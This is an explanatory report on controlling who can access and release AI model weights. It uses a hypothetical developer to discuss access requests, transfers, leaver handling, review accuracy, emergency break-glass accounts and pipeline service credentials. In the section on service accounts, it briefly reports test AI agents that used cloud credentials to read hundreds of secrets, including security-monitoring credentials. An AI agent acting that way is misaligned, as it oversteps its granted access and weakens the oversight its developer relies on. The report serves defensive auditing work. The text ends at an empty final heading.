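Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish lists of their privileged identities or the results of their access audits. They have a good reason, since a list of administrators would tell attackers whom to target. But as a result, outsiders can read that a second employee must approve access without learning how many people can give that approval or how often they refuse.

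Under the EU Code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report describes the security measures and includes any available reports from outside security reviews. The Code doesn't specifically ask for the names of people with access to the weights or the findings of the six-monthly checks.

Anthropic has also promised to commission a third-party review about once a year. The review will focus on whether the company followed its policy's main procedures, rather than on how well they worked. An auditor working inside a company can ask for the full list of identities with access to the weights, and for the request and approval behind each one.

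## How is access granted and withdrawn, and do periodic reviews catch mistakes?

A company uses its joiner-mover-leaver process to grant, change and remove access when people arrive, change jobs or leave. This process produces the requests and approvals behind the company's list of identities. Some mistakes get through, so companies also hold periodic access reviews, in which a responsible person checks a list of who can do what and confirms or removes each entry. Reviewers tend to leave access in place, so a company that relies on reviews to make up for a weak process may leave people with the wrong rights for months.

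The usual reference for the process is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It leaves many values for each organisation to set, including how quickly to disable a leaver's account and how often to review other accounts. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025), for example, combines NIST's controls with values the department chose. A company could therefore follow NIST's control on accounts and still review them only every three years, so an auditor has to ask which values the company set.

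### Joining: request, approval and grant

AC-2 is NIST's control on account management. The text reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* requires an organisation to appoint account managers, set conditions for joining each group or role, specify the privileges of every account, and have designated people approve requests for new accounts. A later item in *AC-2 Account Management* requires the organisation to authorise access based on a valid approval and the intended use of the system.

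Suppose Ostrey hires an engineer to maintain its weight store. Her manager submits a request that states the system, the level of access and the reason. The person responsible for the weight store approves the request. An administrator then grants the access, and someone else checks the new account against the approved request.

The request needs both the manager and the owner because they know different things. Kern (2026), in a dissertation on the quality of access data, notes that a department head may know what tasks employees do, while a system administrator may know what a permission does. Ostrey's manager might ask for "model maintenance" without realising that this role can also move the production alias.

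The final comparison is easy to skip, because by then the engineer has her access and everyone else has moved on.

### A wrong grant at the US Treasury

The US Treasury skipped that comparison in January 2025. Its Bureau of the Fiscal Service runs the systems most federal bodies use to make payments. A new employee on the department's DOGE team, part of a presidential programme to modernise government technology, was to study these systems, and the bureau planned to let him view data but not change it. Gioeli (2025), a senior bureau official, states in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* that the employee could connect only through a bureau laptop that logged his activity, and could edit copies of the source code only in a separate environment with no route to the live systems.

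Even so, an administrator gave his account the power to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to submit payment files. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that comments on the access request had switched the level back and forth between "read-only" and "read/write", and that the last entry before approval was "read/write". Treasury officials said this confused the administrator. The bureau had no process for checking that the access it granted matched the access it had approved.

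GAO treats the missing check as part of the cause. But simply comparing the account with the request might not have caught the error, because the account matched the request's last line. The request also has to be clear, so Ostrey's form could have a single field for the level of access and lock it once the owner approves. Any later change would then need a new approval.

Gioeli and GAO disagree about the exposure window, the period when an identity held access it should not have had. In his declaration of 11 February, Gioeli wrote that the employee's account wrongly had the power to alter payments on 5 February, when the employee logged in during a supervised session, and that staff discovered the error the next morning. GAO, using the system's logs, dates the error from 31 January to 1 February, before the employee had login details, so he never had a chance to use that power. Neither found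 any sign that he changed data.

GAO describes its findings on access as preliminary, but its dates are probably the better evidence because they come from account logs, whereas the bureau was still examining the employee's activity when Gioeli wrote. For the same reason, an auditor at Ostrey who needs to know which releases fell within an exposure window should ask for the logs as well as the manager's recollection.

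The bureau also gave the employee access although he had not signed its security rules, which Treasury policy requires people to do first. Officials assumed he had signed because he had a bureau laptop, and staff normally have to sign before they get one. Ostrey could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone in its approvers' group has completed the training for approvers.

A mistake like this can occur even where most controls work. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (June 2026) gave the bureau's sensitive payment systems a fairly favourable overall assessment.

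### Moving: why transfers are the hard case

When an employee changes teams, nothing stops working if the company forgets to remove her old access rights. A new employee without access will complain, and a departure gives HR an obvious reason to close an account. But an employee who transfers asks for new rights, gets them and has no reason to mention the old ones. Her old team may even want her to keep them for a few weeks so she can help her successor.

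Suppose Mara, an evaluator who is one of Ostrey's nine approvers, joins the team that trains the models. She gets the right to register new versions, and nobody removes her right to approve them. Since Ostrey's rule doesn't stop people from approving versions they registered, Mara can now approve her own models. Both rights were properly approved when she received them, so an auditor who checked the two requests would spot the problem only by also comparing her rights with her current job.

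NIST covers transfers in control PS-5. *Organizational Control: Personnel Transfer* reproduces the wording of the catalogue's fourth revision, under which the organisation confirms whether the person still needs their current access, changes it where necessary and notifies the people it has designated. AC-2 also requires the organisation to tell account managers when a person's need to know changes, which matters because duties can change without a formal transfer. If Mara had started helping the training team two days a week, her job title would have stayed the same and the personnel department might have had nothing to report.

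A stricter procedure treats a transfer as a departure followed by an arrival. The employee's old rights end on the transfer date, and the employee requests whatever the new job requires. If the old team needs help during the handover, the system's owner can grant an extension with an end date, which software can enforce. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces NIST's controls, one optional addition to AC-2 is to remove or disable temporary accounts automatically after a set time.

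Kern describes a search for leftover access at a large pharmaceutical technology producer with 35,559 digital identities and 13,801 roles, which are bundles of permissions. The researchers used logs of past changes to see which roles people usually gained or lost when they moved to a particular department or job. They turned the strongest patterns into rules and looked for people whose current roles contradicted them. Twenty rules produced 1,157 suspicious role assignments. The company's experts examined a selection and agreed that it included likely cases of excess access. Checking all the assignments would have taken too much work, so nobody knows how many were real mistakes.

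Ostrey has too few approvers for statistics of this kind, but it can get much of the benefit by manually comparing recent transfers with the list of approvers.

### Leaving: disabled accounts and surviving credentials

NIST's *PS-4 Personnel Termination* lists disabling a leaver's access and revoking their credentials as separate steps. Credentials include passwords, keys and tokens (codes that a program presents in place of a password).

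Disabling an Ostrey engineer's account in the company's central directory prevents new sign-ins through the directory but can leave other access in place. When the engineer last signed in, another system may have issued a token that it accepts until it expires, without checking the directory again. A token from the day before might therefore still work. Some access never goes through the directory. A former engineer with a local MLflow account could still log in if they could reach the server.

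UpGuard's *PS-4*, a security vendor's commentary on the control, argues that the real threat is access nobody knows about. Its examples include service accounts, shared credentials and logins to online software that bypass the central directory. UpGuard has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but NIST also addresses shared accounts. AC-2 requires an organisation to have a process for changing a shared account's password when someone leaves the group that uses it. If two Ostrey administrators share an account and one leaves, closing that person's own account does not change the shared password, which they still know.

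NIST also asks organisations to keep access to the information and systems the leaver controlled. Without that access, an organisation may have a reason to leave the old account open. For example, disabling a departing model owner's Databricks account might interrupt the deployment jobs that run with its credentials. Transferring the model to a new owner first avoids this.

Treasury and bureau policy allows two business days to remove a departing user's access. The bureau removed the DOGE employee's access on the day he resigned, but it didn't hold the required exit interview because it had no procedure for people who leave unexpectedly.

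Two days may be too long to leave an account active after a dismissal. According to Open Security Architecture, NIST notes that organisations sometimes consider disabling an account before telling its user they are being dismissed. Under another addition to AC-2, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation sets a deadline for disabling the accounts of high-risk people, such as those believed, on reliable evidence, to intend harm.

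### The Cash App download

A former employee of Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, downloaded customer reports on 10 December 2021. According to Block (2022), this person had regular access to the reports while employed there but took them without permission after leaving. The reports contained customers' names and brokerage account numbers and, for some customers, the value of their portfolio, their holdings or one day's trading. Block notified 8.2 million current and former customers (Paganini, 2022, *Block discloses data breach involving Cash App potentially impacting 8.2 million US customers*).

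Block announced the download on 4 April 2022, almost four months after it happened, and said it had "recently" identified the incident. Vumetric's *Block claims ex-employee downloaded customer data after leaving firm* (2022) noted that the announcement did not explain how the former employee got in. Block may have left the account open, or a token or shared password may have kept working, in which case closing the account sooner might not have prevented the download.

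The former employee needed only read access, whereas someone who left Ostrey might still have write access to the weight store.

### What a sound review needs

A review can only correct access that appears on its list. Ostrey's list should therefore come from the registry, the weight store, the pipeline and the serving system, rather than from the release policy. The list should also show effective access and include local and service accounts. Whoever produces it should record the date, the query and the number of entries, so that someone else can check that the reviewer received every entry.

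Even a complete list of accounts can miss people who are able to see the data. A second member of the Treasury's DOGE team had no account on the payment systems, but he could ask bureau staff to open a system and show him particular data. The bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems he saw, because this kind of access left no logs directly linked to him.

Reviewers have to understand the rights they are reviewing. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, explain that permissions may lack meaningful names and descriptions, so reviewers guess and tend to keep unnecessary access. A department head who sees "ALL PRIVILEGES" beside a schema name may not know whether to keep that access, but would find a description such as "Can change which model customers get" much easier to judge.

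Reviewers also shouldn't decide on their own access. If Ostrey's release manager is one of the nine approvers, she can review the other eight, and someone outside the group should review her. Having two approvers review each other would also be unwise, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

Some products make removal easier than approval. In Oracle's *Perform Access Review*, a person keeps a right only if every assigned reviewer approves it, and any one of them can revoke it. This is reasonable for rights over releases, though it takes more of the reviewers' time.

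A decision to remove access has no effect until someone carries it out. The best proof of removal is an access list that the system produces afterwards, showing that the person no longer has the right. A closed ticket is weaker evidence because the administrator may have removed a right granted directly to the person without noticing that they also have it through a group.

### How accurate are reviewers?

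Groll (2025) gives figures for one company-wide quarterly review at a European organisation with more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make about whether an employee should keep a permission, an average of more than 80 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided. Groll says this undecided share is not unusual in a review of this size, since reviewers fall ill or have technical trouble. A company needs a rule for undecided cases, because otherwise the access continues.

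A low removal rate could mean that most of the access was correct, especially in a company that reviews it every quarter. But the reviewers did make some mistakes. The researchers built a statistical model of each reviewer from their decisions. For each permission a reviewer had kept, the other reviewers' models voted on whether to keep it, with more weight given to models based on similar cases. Kern reports that in the part of the data used for evaluation, this method flagged 33 approvals as doubtful, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 were errors. The software picked out the approvals that looked most suspicious, so this isn't the error rate for the whole review.

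Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists how much of the access in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their average estimate was 22.8%. If the same share applied at Groll's company, its reviewers removed only about one in twenty of the excess permissions. The comparison is rough because the specialists were estimating for organisations in general. Still, a company could complete every review on time and find few of the mistakes.

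People do much better when the task is small and the right answer is clear. Baumer and colleagues had 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics or IT security, review 160 permissions in an imaginary marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive, and a one-page document explained what each team did. The participants took 22 minutes on average. Of the permissions they kept, 21.6% were excessive, down from 50%. The published averages imply that they caught about three quarters of the excessive permissions and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 legitimate ones.

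Even these participants leaned towards approval, keeping 56% of the permissions when they should have kept 50%. This tendency is probably stronger at work, where managers soon hear about it if they remove a permission that a colleague needs, but may never hear about an unnecessary one they keep. They also share the blame for keeping it with everyone who approved it before.

The experiment also tested preselected answers. One group saw every permission already marked "accept", another saw every permission marked "reject", and a third saw no preselection. Participants who saw "reject" kept 52% of the permissions, compared with 58% in the group with no preselection. But they also removed more legitimate permissions, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both kinds of preselection saved time.

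The time participants took did not predict the quality of their decisions overall, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did considerably worse than average. An auditor might therefore treat a very quick review as a warning sign, without assuming that a slow one was careful. Requiring a written reason for each decision doesn't guarantee careful thought either. One specialist recalled a reviewer who typed question marks into every box.

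Better software seems to help more with efficiency than with accuracy. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people involved in access reviews, who described problems with the number of decisions, technical complexity, frequent reviews, human error and exceptional cases. They concluded that reviewers need to know about users' jobs and the history of their access, and designed a new interface called AuthzMap. In an exploratory study with 340 participants, they compared it with two commercial systems on seven tasks. AuthzMap improved efficiency in five tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. In *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, Jaferian gives 430 participants for what appears to be the same comparison.

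None of these studies involved a model registry. Ostrey's list of 31 identities would be far shorter than the one in Groll's company, which should help. But Ostrey's reviewers would have to understand what it means to move an alias or write to a storage folder, which is probably harder than deciding who in a marketing department needs the graphics software.

### How long a missed leaver keeps access

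Suppose Ostrey reviews access every 90 days, and each review catches 70% of stale access, meaning access that people no longer need. An engineer leaves, and the leaver process misses one of their accounts. On average, the account keeps its access for about 84 days:

45 + 90 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 84

The 45 days is the average wait for the next review, since the engineer could leave at any point in the 90 days between reviews. Each review has a 30% chance of missing the account, and each miss adds another 90 days. The expected number of misses is 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + ... = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which adds roughly 39 days.

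Some accounts stay active much longer than the average of 84 days. Out of 1,000 missed leavers, 700 would lose their access at the first review, 210 at the second and 63 at the third. The remaining 27 would still have it at least 180 days after leaving. At 24 releases a year, even an account that lasted the average time would stay active through five or six releases.

The same calculation for other intervals and catch rates gives these averages:

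| Time between reviews | Reviews catch 70% | Reviews catch 50% | Reviews catch 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 28 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| 90 days | 84 days | 135 days | 405 days |
| 180 days, about the EU Code's interval | 167 days | 270 days | 810 days |

A monthly review that catches 20% does no better than a quarterly one that catches 50%. More frequent reviews may also each be less effective, since Jaferian and colleagues found that people already struggled with how often they had to do them. The 70% figure is an assumption and may be too high, because it is close to what participants achieved with a one-page guide and a clear right answer. If the real figure were closer to the one in twenty that the specialists' estimate suggests, a missed leaver would keep access for almost five years on average.

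The calculation rests on several other assumptions:

- People are equally likely to leave at any point between reviews.
- Every review takes place on time and includes the account.
- An administrator removes the access on the day of the review.
- Nothing else ends the access, such as an expiring password.
- Each review has the same chance of catching the account, whatever happened at earlier reviews.

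The last assumption, that each review is an independent attempt, is the least realistic. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a stale account in March may well miss it again in June. In the extreme case, reviewers always recognise the same 70% of stale accounts and never recognise the other 30%. After four reviews, 30% of the missed leavers would then still have access, compared with less than 1% if the reviews were independent. Giving the list to a different reviewer each time would probably help.

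Identifying former employees takes little judgement, so Ostrey can automate it instead of waiting for a reviewer. Every night, a program can compare the accounts in each system with the current staff list and report any account whose owner has left. NIST's additions to PS-4 include automatic notices of departures and automatic disabling of access. If Ostrey acted on the report each morning, a missed leaver with a named account would keep it for about a day instead of 84 days. The report would not catch Mara, who is still on the staff list and whose right to approve looks the same as the other eight approvers'.

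## Can emergency access exist without defeating the approval rule?

Two of Ostrey's 31 identities are its emergency, or break-glass, accounts, which staff should use rarely and review after every use. These accounts can override the approval rule, but Ostrey can avoid most of the conflict by limiting emergency rights to withdrawing a model or restoring an approved one. An emergency release of an unapproved version then becomes a rare exception that somebody examines individually.

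### Why a developer needs a way in

Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts describes several ways a company can be locked out. The identity provider, which checks everyone's sign-in, may go down. A mobile network failure may prevent administrators from receiving their login codes. Good security practice can also cause a lockout. Suppose a company gives nobody permanent administrator rights and requires approval to activate them, but hasn't chosen any approvers. Requests then go by default to the active administrators, and if there are none, nobody can approve them.

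InfoQ (2026) reports that circular dependencies had slowed the response to past outages at Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites. Staff needed tools that relied on the systems they were trying to repair. After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare made new break-glass procedures part of its highest-priority engineering project, which it completed in 2026.

A model developer may also need emergency access because of a fault in the model itself. Suppose customers discover on a Saturday night that Ostrey's new model gives dangerous drug doses. The previous version was safe, but the identity provider is down, so the engineers who could switch back can't sign in. On another night the identity provider might work, but Ostrey might need to release a corrected version when only one approver is awake.

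Some products offer an emergency override without a special account. Google's Binary Authorization blocks software packages that break a company's deployment policy, much as Ostrey's pipeline refuses unsigned versions. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, a user can run a blocked package by adding one label to the deployment file. An older form of the label still works, so a company that wants to restrict the override has to cover both forms. An auditor who asks only for a list of emergency accounts would miss this override.

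### One use, from the safe to the review

On that Saturday night, an Ostrey engineer starts by fetching a hardware security key from a safe. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, with their credentials kept in fireproof safes in separate places. The accounts shouldn't depend on the usual identity provider, an employee's phone or the login method that other administrators use. Because they also shouldn't belong to any one person, a sign-in log may show only the account's name, and Ostrey needs a separate record of who opened the safe. Microsoft also allows a personal emergency account for each administrator, which makes it clearer who acted but increases the number of powerful accounts.

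A second person confirms that the emergency is real and watches what the engineer does. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes a control that requires two authorised people for chosen actions. NIST advises organisations to consider this control's risk when public safety requires an immediate response. If the second person doesn't answer the phone, Ostrey has to decide whether to leave a dangerous model online.

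The sign-in then triggers an alert to other administrators. In Microsoft's sample set-up, any sign-in by a listed account triggers the alert, but the company has to list each account, so a third emergency account would trigger nothing until someone added it. The company also chooses how often the system checks for sign-ins. With an hourly check, the alert could arrive long after somebody has moved an alias and moved it back.

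How long the access should last is more contentious. NIST's control AC-2(2) requires organisations to remove or disable emergency accounts automatically after a set time. The control covers accounts that an organisation creates during a crisis, not permanent ones like Ostrey's, though an auditor might cite it against them. NIST separately describes "accounts of last resort", which remain available for situations such as a network outage, and exempts them from automatic removal. Microsoft likewise recommends that emergency accounts hold the top administrator role permanently.

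*The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that permanent emergency rights contribute to the incidents they are supposed to fix, because attackers can use them too. It recommends accounts that can only request temporary rights, with approval from several people. Aurelius and Vitruvius (2026) also call for two authorisations and automatic expiry in their pattern for privileged access. These designs leave attackers fewer permanent rights to steal, but they fail if the approval system itself has broken.

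Ostrey could limit permanent emergency rights to restoring sign-in and make emergency rights over models temporary. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes something similar for medical records, with a signed token that specifies what the holder may see and for how long. Ostrey's token might let its holder restore version 11 before 4 a.m. and do nothing else. But an account that can repair the sign-in system can often grant itself other rights, so that account would still belong among the 31.

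A time limit should also cover any setting that the engineer changes. Google's Cloud Run, a service for running software, requires a written justification to override a deployment check, but Google Cloud warns that one configuration edit can make all later deployments bypass the check. Closing the engineer's session would not undo that edit.

While the engineer works, the system should record each action and who took it. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) describes emergency access to medical records as temporary, auditable and attributable to an authenticated user. Its example screen asks for a username, a password and a reason, and warns that the system will flag everything the user does next. Ostrey's system should also record which version users were getting before and after the session.

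After the emergency, Ostrey should change any password, PIN or safe combination that the people involved learned, and check that the key is back in the safe. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing credentials every 90 days, and immediately after staff changes.

Finally, someone who took no part in the session reviews it. Microsoft asks reviewers to decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then to compare the person's actions with its intended purpose. Drills need a proper review too, because monitoring staff know about them in advance and expect the alert, so misuse during a drill could more easily go unnoticed. Microsoft recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days, which would produce about eight drill sign-ins a year across Ostrey's two accounts.

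### Hospitals where the exception became normal

Hospitals have long let staff override access rules, because a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient assigned to someone else. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital where staff could do this. They found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was so large, and the reasons staff gave so uninformative, that auditing it for misuse was infeasible.

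*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. Staff had used overrides to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had used an override. The paper mentions 12,298 staff, but it's unclear whether that is everyone with access or only those who used an override. If it is everyone, roughly 5,500 people used one.

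Norwegian guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, requires a documented justification each time staff grant themselves access, and treats each case as a departure from normal procedure that someone must follow up. But a Norwegian simulation, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, concluded that a large hospital could not audit all such cases, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job.

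Software can reduce the work of reviewing accesses by looking for an ordinary explanation for each one, such as an appointment with the patient. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, note that one American health system logged more than 4 million accesses in a week. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) reports that their method could explain over 94% of accesses. If it explained 94% of that week's log, more than 240,000 entries would remain for someone to examine.

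These figures can't predict how often a model developer would use its emergency accounts. Hospitals have thousands of staff and unpredictable work, and most of their overrides let someone read a record, whereas an override at Ostrey could change what every customer gets. The priorities also differ. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that access to information takes precedence over privacy in a medical crisis. Ostrey can usually avoid a crisis by scheduling its 24 releases a year.

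Overrides became routine because the normal rule didn't fit people's work, and that reason may still apply. If Ostrey's approvers are hard to find on Friday evenings, engineers may start describing Friday's releases as emergencies. Three emergency releases out of 24 would be few enough to examine individually, but one release in eight would have bypassed the rule. Ostrey would then do better to make approvers easier to reach than to tighten its emergency policy.

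### Withdrawing or restoring a model, but not releasing one

Preuveneers and Joosen describe a proposal by Povey to let people exceed their rights if the system can later reverse the effects. Ostrey could apply this idea by giving its emergency account only two commands over models. One would stop serving a model. The other would send the pipeline a request to serve an earlier version, and the pipeline would count that version's signatures as usual. The account couldn't write weight files, add approvals or change the rule.

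This would have solved the drug-dose problem within minutes. Every version available to users, even during the emergency, would still have two approvals, so the auditor could keep relying on the rule. One person could safely use either command alone, since the worst result of misuse would usually be an outage or an outdated model. An outage can be serious, so the alert and the review would still matter.

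The software itself has to enforce the limits, because ordinary permissions often can't allow someone to restore an approved version without also letting them switch to an unapproved one. In Databricks, for example, an emergency account that owned a model could apparently bypass the approval rule by moving the alias, even if staff were told to restore only approved versions.

The design also fails in some emergencies, and the hardest are those in which the safety fix is itself a new version. Suppose a newly discovered phrase makes every version of Ostrey's model reveal private data, and engineers have a corrected version ready by 3 a.m. Restoring an older version wouldn't help. Withdrawing the model would stop the leak, but it could cause harm if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* justifies its override with cases like this, in which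 an emergency fix doesn't follow the required release process.

Ostrey could handle most such cases by keeping two approvers on call. With nine approvers sharing the duty equally, each would be on call 11 to 12 weeks a year. The approvers could agree in advance on a shorter set of tests for urgent fixes. They would have less evidence than usual, but two people would still have examined the version before users got it.

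An older version may also be unsafe. If Ostrey withdrew version 8 because of a security flaw, its two signatures would remain in the registry, so someone could use the emergency account to restore the flawed version. Ostrey would need to mark version 8 as unfit to restore and have the pipeline check for that mark. If a new model has no earlier version, the only choice is to withdraw it.

If the registry is down, the pipeline cannot count signatures. Refusing every version would then prevent anyone from restoring a safe one, while accepting every version would let people bypass the approval rule during an outage. Ostrey could keep a copy of the last approved version near the serving system, along with its digest and a protected record of its approvals.

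For a few models, an outage might be dangerous enough that Ostrey also wants an emergency release right. It could require two people to use this right, limit it to one version with a recorded digest, and have the pipeline stop serving that version after 24 hours unless two approvers sign. The cutoff wouldn't undo harm users had already suffered, and an auditor couldn't count the release as one that passed the approval rule. For most models, it is better to keep approvers on call and accept that Ostrey may sometimes have to withdraw a model for a few hours.

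### The records an auditor needs

For each use of an emergency account or override, an auditor should ask for:

- the reason for the use, the time it began and the name of the person who declared the emergency;
- the names of the person who used the credential and the second person, with the safe's access record if the account is shared;
- the sign-in or override log, and proof that the alert reached someone who wasn't involved;
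- a record of every action, including any change to permissions or settings;
- the version users were getting before and after, with its digest and approvals;
- proof that the access ended, that staff reversed any temporary settings, and that they changed the credentials;
- the review, with its date, its author and its conclusion about whether the actions fitted the emergency;
- for an emergency release, any approvals that came later, or proof that the version was withdrawn.

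The auditor should start from system logs that the accounts' users can't alter and look for a review of each use, because starting from the completed reviews would miss any use that nobody reviewed. If the logs show 11 sign-ins in a year and Ostrey can produce reviews for eight drills and two emergencies, the remaining sign-in needs an explanation.

Reviewing sign-ins alone may not reveal every bypass. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* describes a security alert that flags any deployment with the override label as a possible threat, whoever made it. Google Cloud's audit logs also include "fail open" events, in which software runs because the system couldn't complete the policy check, and "dry run" events, in which the system records a violation without blocking it. In both cases, software can run without passing the check, even though nobody has opened a safe or declared an emergency.

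## Who controls the credentials that machines use to release models?

Most releases at Ostrey are not emergencies, and in those the release pipeline moves the files to the serving system under its own service account. Five of Ostrey's 31 identities, including this one, are service accounts, which programs use. Anyone who obtains a program's credential, usually a key or a token, can do anything the program can do.

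### How the pipeline's account releases a model

The release job uses the pipeline account's credential to look up the signatures in the registry, fetch the files from the weight store, and deliver them to the serving system. The serving system accepts the files because they come from that account.

The pipeline's code counts the signatures, and the serving system accepts files from the pipeline's account without counting again. Someone who copied the account's credential to a laptop could deliver files without running the code that counts signatures. The approval rule would still be switched on, and an auditor who tested the pipeline that day would still see it refuse a version with only one signature.

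Ostrey could narrow this gap by having the registry issue a signed record of each approval and the serving system check that record before loading anything. Someone who stole the pipeline's credential would then also need to forge the record. Administrators of the registry and the serving system could still bypass the check.

### Who shares the account's power

Ostrey's access list has a single entry for the pipeline, but its power may extend to:

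- anyone who can read the key, which may be in a secrets manager (a service for storing credentials), the pipeline's settings, a backup or an old chat message;
- anyone who can edit the job, for example by adding a line that delivers a different file or prints the key;
- anyone who can act as the account, since cloud platforms let an administrator give one identity the right to use another without handing over a key;
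- anyone who can create a new key for the account or give other people these rights.

A job also loads scripts and software packages from elsewhere, so some people who can change those can change what the job does without permission to edit the job itself. GitHub Security Lab has reported pipeline jobs that ran untrusted code and could have given it their write access and secrets. At Ostrey, the person who maintains a small testing script might have more power over releases than an approver.

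One credential can also lead to many others. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) that OpenAI was testing got into some of the company's research systems. According to OpenAI's report, the agents used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's secret storage service, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A list of the first credential's rights would have greatly understated what its holder could do.

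Suppose an Ostrey engineer is fixing a failed release and pastes the pipeline's key into a shared project's settings. Fourteen people can read those settings, and four of them are already among the 31, so the count rises to 41 although nobody has changed a permission in the registry, the weight store or the serving system.

The logs may not show which of those people used the key, because they record each action under the pipeline's name. An auditor might find 25 deliveries to the serving system in a year with 24 approved releases and be unable to tell from that name who made the extra one. The address of the computer that connected could help, unless the person ran the command inside the pipeline.

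### Stored keys and short-lived tokens

A stored key is a long string of characters that a program keeps and presents whenever it needs access. Unless the company restricts it, the key works for anyone who has it, from anywhere, until it expires or someone cancels it.

PyPI's *Incident Report Leaked Admin Personal Access Token* (2024) concerns a credential of this kind. PyPI distributes Python software, and an access token belonging to one of its administrators leaked through software images on Docker Hub, a public site. Docker Hub keeps no history for removed images, so PyPI had to get the publication dates from JFrog, the software company that found the token. Without those dates, PyPI would have struggled to say when the exposure began.

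The alternative is a token that the pipeline receives only while it is running a particular job:

1. The release job starts, and the system running it issues a signed statement that identifies the job, its code and the branch (the line of development) that the code came from.
2. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a rule that Ostrey wrote in advance.
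4. If they match, the provider issues a token that carries only the rights needed for a release and expires after, say, an hour.

With short-lived tokens, nobody has to store a long-lived key that could be pasted into the wrong place. With 24 releases a year and a one-hour token for each, Ostrey's tokens would be valid for a total of 24 hours a year, compared with 8,760 hours for a key that never expires.

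That comparison makes the tokens look safer than they are. A person who can start or edit the release job can get a new token at any time, and an hour is long enough to release a model. The rule in step 3 also has to be narrow, for example by naming the release job and its protected branch. If it accepts any job that runs Ostrey's code, a trainee's test job could receive release rights. Anyone who can edit the rule can grant those rights, and anyone who holds the key that signs the statements can impersonate any job. These people should be counted even if they have never seen a credential for the pipeline.

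Short-lived tokens still prevent a large class of accidents. They do little to stop insiders who control the job, so Ostrey would also need a second engineer to approve changes to the job and the rule.

### Ownership, scope and rotation

Every service account needs an owner who can explain what it does and decide whether it should keep its access. Often the only name attached to an account belongs to the engineer who created it, who may have left years ago. NIST's control AC-2 applies to service accounts as well as people's accounts, so a company that follows it should already have someone responsible for each service account. Ostrey would do well to name a deputy too, since the owner of the release pipeline will sometimes be on holiday.

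The owner's first job is to limit the account's scope. Ostrey's pipeline has to read signatures and weight files and deliver the weight files to the serving system. It doesn't have to write to the weight store, add approvals or change the list of approvers. Without those three rights, someone who stole the credential could still deliver a bad model but couldn't use the same credential to forge a matching record in the registry. Anyone who compared the registry with the serving system would see the mismatch.

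Default settings can undo this work. If a team doesn't choose an account for its jobs, they may run under one that the cloud platform created automatically, with rights broad enough to suit many customers. If every job in a project uses that default account, a researcher's experiment may have the same rights as the release pipeline. W&B creates a similar problem inside a registry by automatically giving service accounts the Member role, which lets them move ordinary aliases. Ostrey can avoid this by creating a separate account for each job and granting it only the rights that job uses.

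Rotating a key means issuing a new one and cancelling the old one. Teams sometimes delay cancelling the old key because they aren't sure which programs still use it, and until they cancel it, both keys work. If Ostrey rotates a key every 90 days and someone copies it at a random moment, the copy works for another 45 days on average, during which Ostrey makes about three releases. Ostrey should therefore also rotate a key whenever someone who could read it leaves, as AC-2 requires for shared passwords.

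Rotating a key doesn't help against people who can still read the place where it is stored, because they can read the new key as soon as it arrives. Rotation is also no substitute for cutting back an account that has too much access, because the new key grants the same access as the old one.

### Why reviews designed for people miss these accounts

The joiner-mover-leaver process starts when the personnel department records a change, and that department has no record of service accounts. The nightly comparison with the staff list can't match the pipeline to an employee. Ostrey could extend the comparison to check whether each account's owner is still on the list and still works in the relevant team.

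These accounts are also hard to check in periodic reviews. A manager can compare Mara's rights with her job, but may not know what "svc-sync-03" does or what would stop working without it. Reviewers already lean towards keeping access, and the risk of causing an outage gives them another reason to.

To make a sensible decision about an account, a reviewer needs to know which program uses it, when the program last used it, which of the account's rights the program used, and who can obtain the credential. The last item is easy to forget, but 40 people may be able to read an account's key even when the account has only the rights its job requires.

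Unusual activity is easier to spot in a program's account than in a person's, because programs tend to work in a regular pattern. The pipeline's account should make 24 deliveries a year, each shortly after a second signature. An extra delivery, or one from an unfamiliar computer, stands out far more than an engineer logging in late at night. An auditor can learn much less from regular use about whether an account has too many rights, because the account may do a small, harmless job every day and never use the powerful rights it also holds.

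### What Hugging Face changed in 2024

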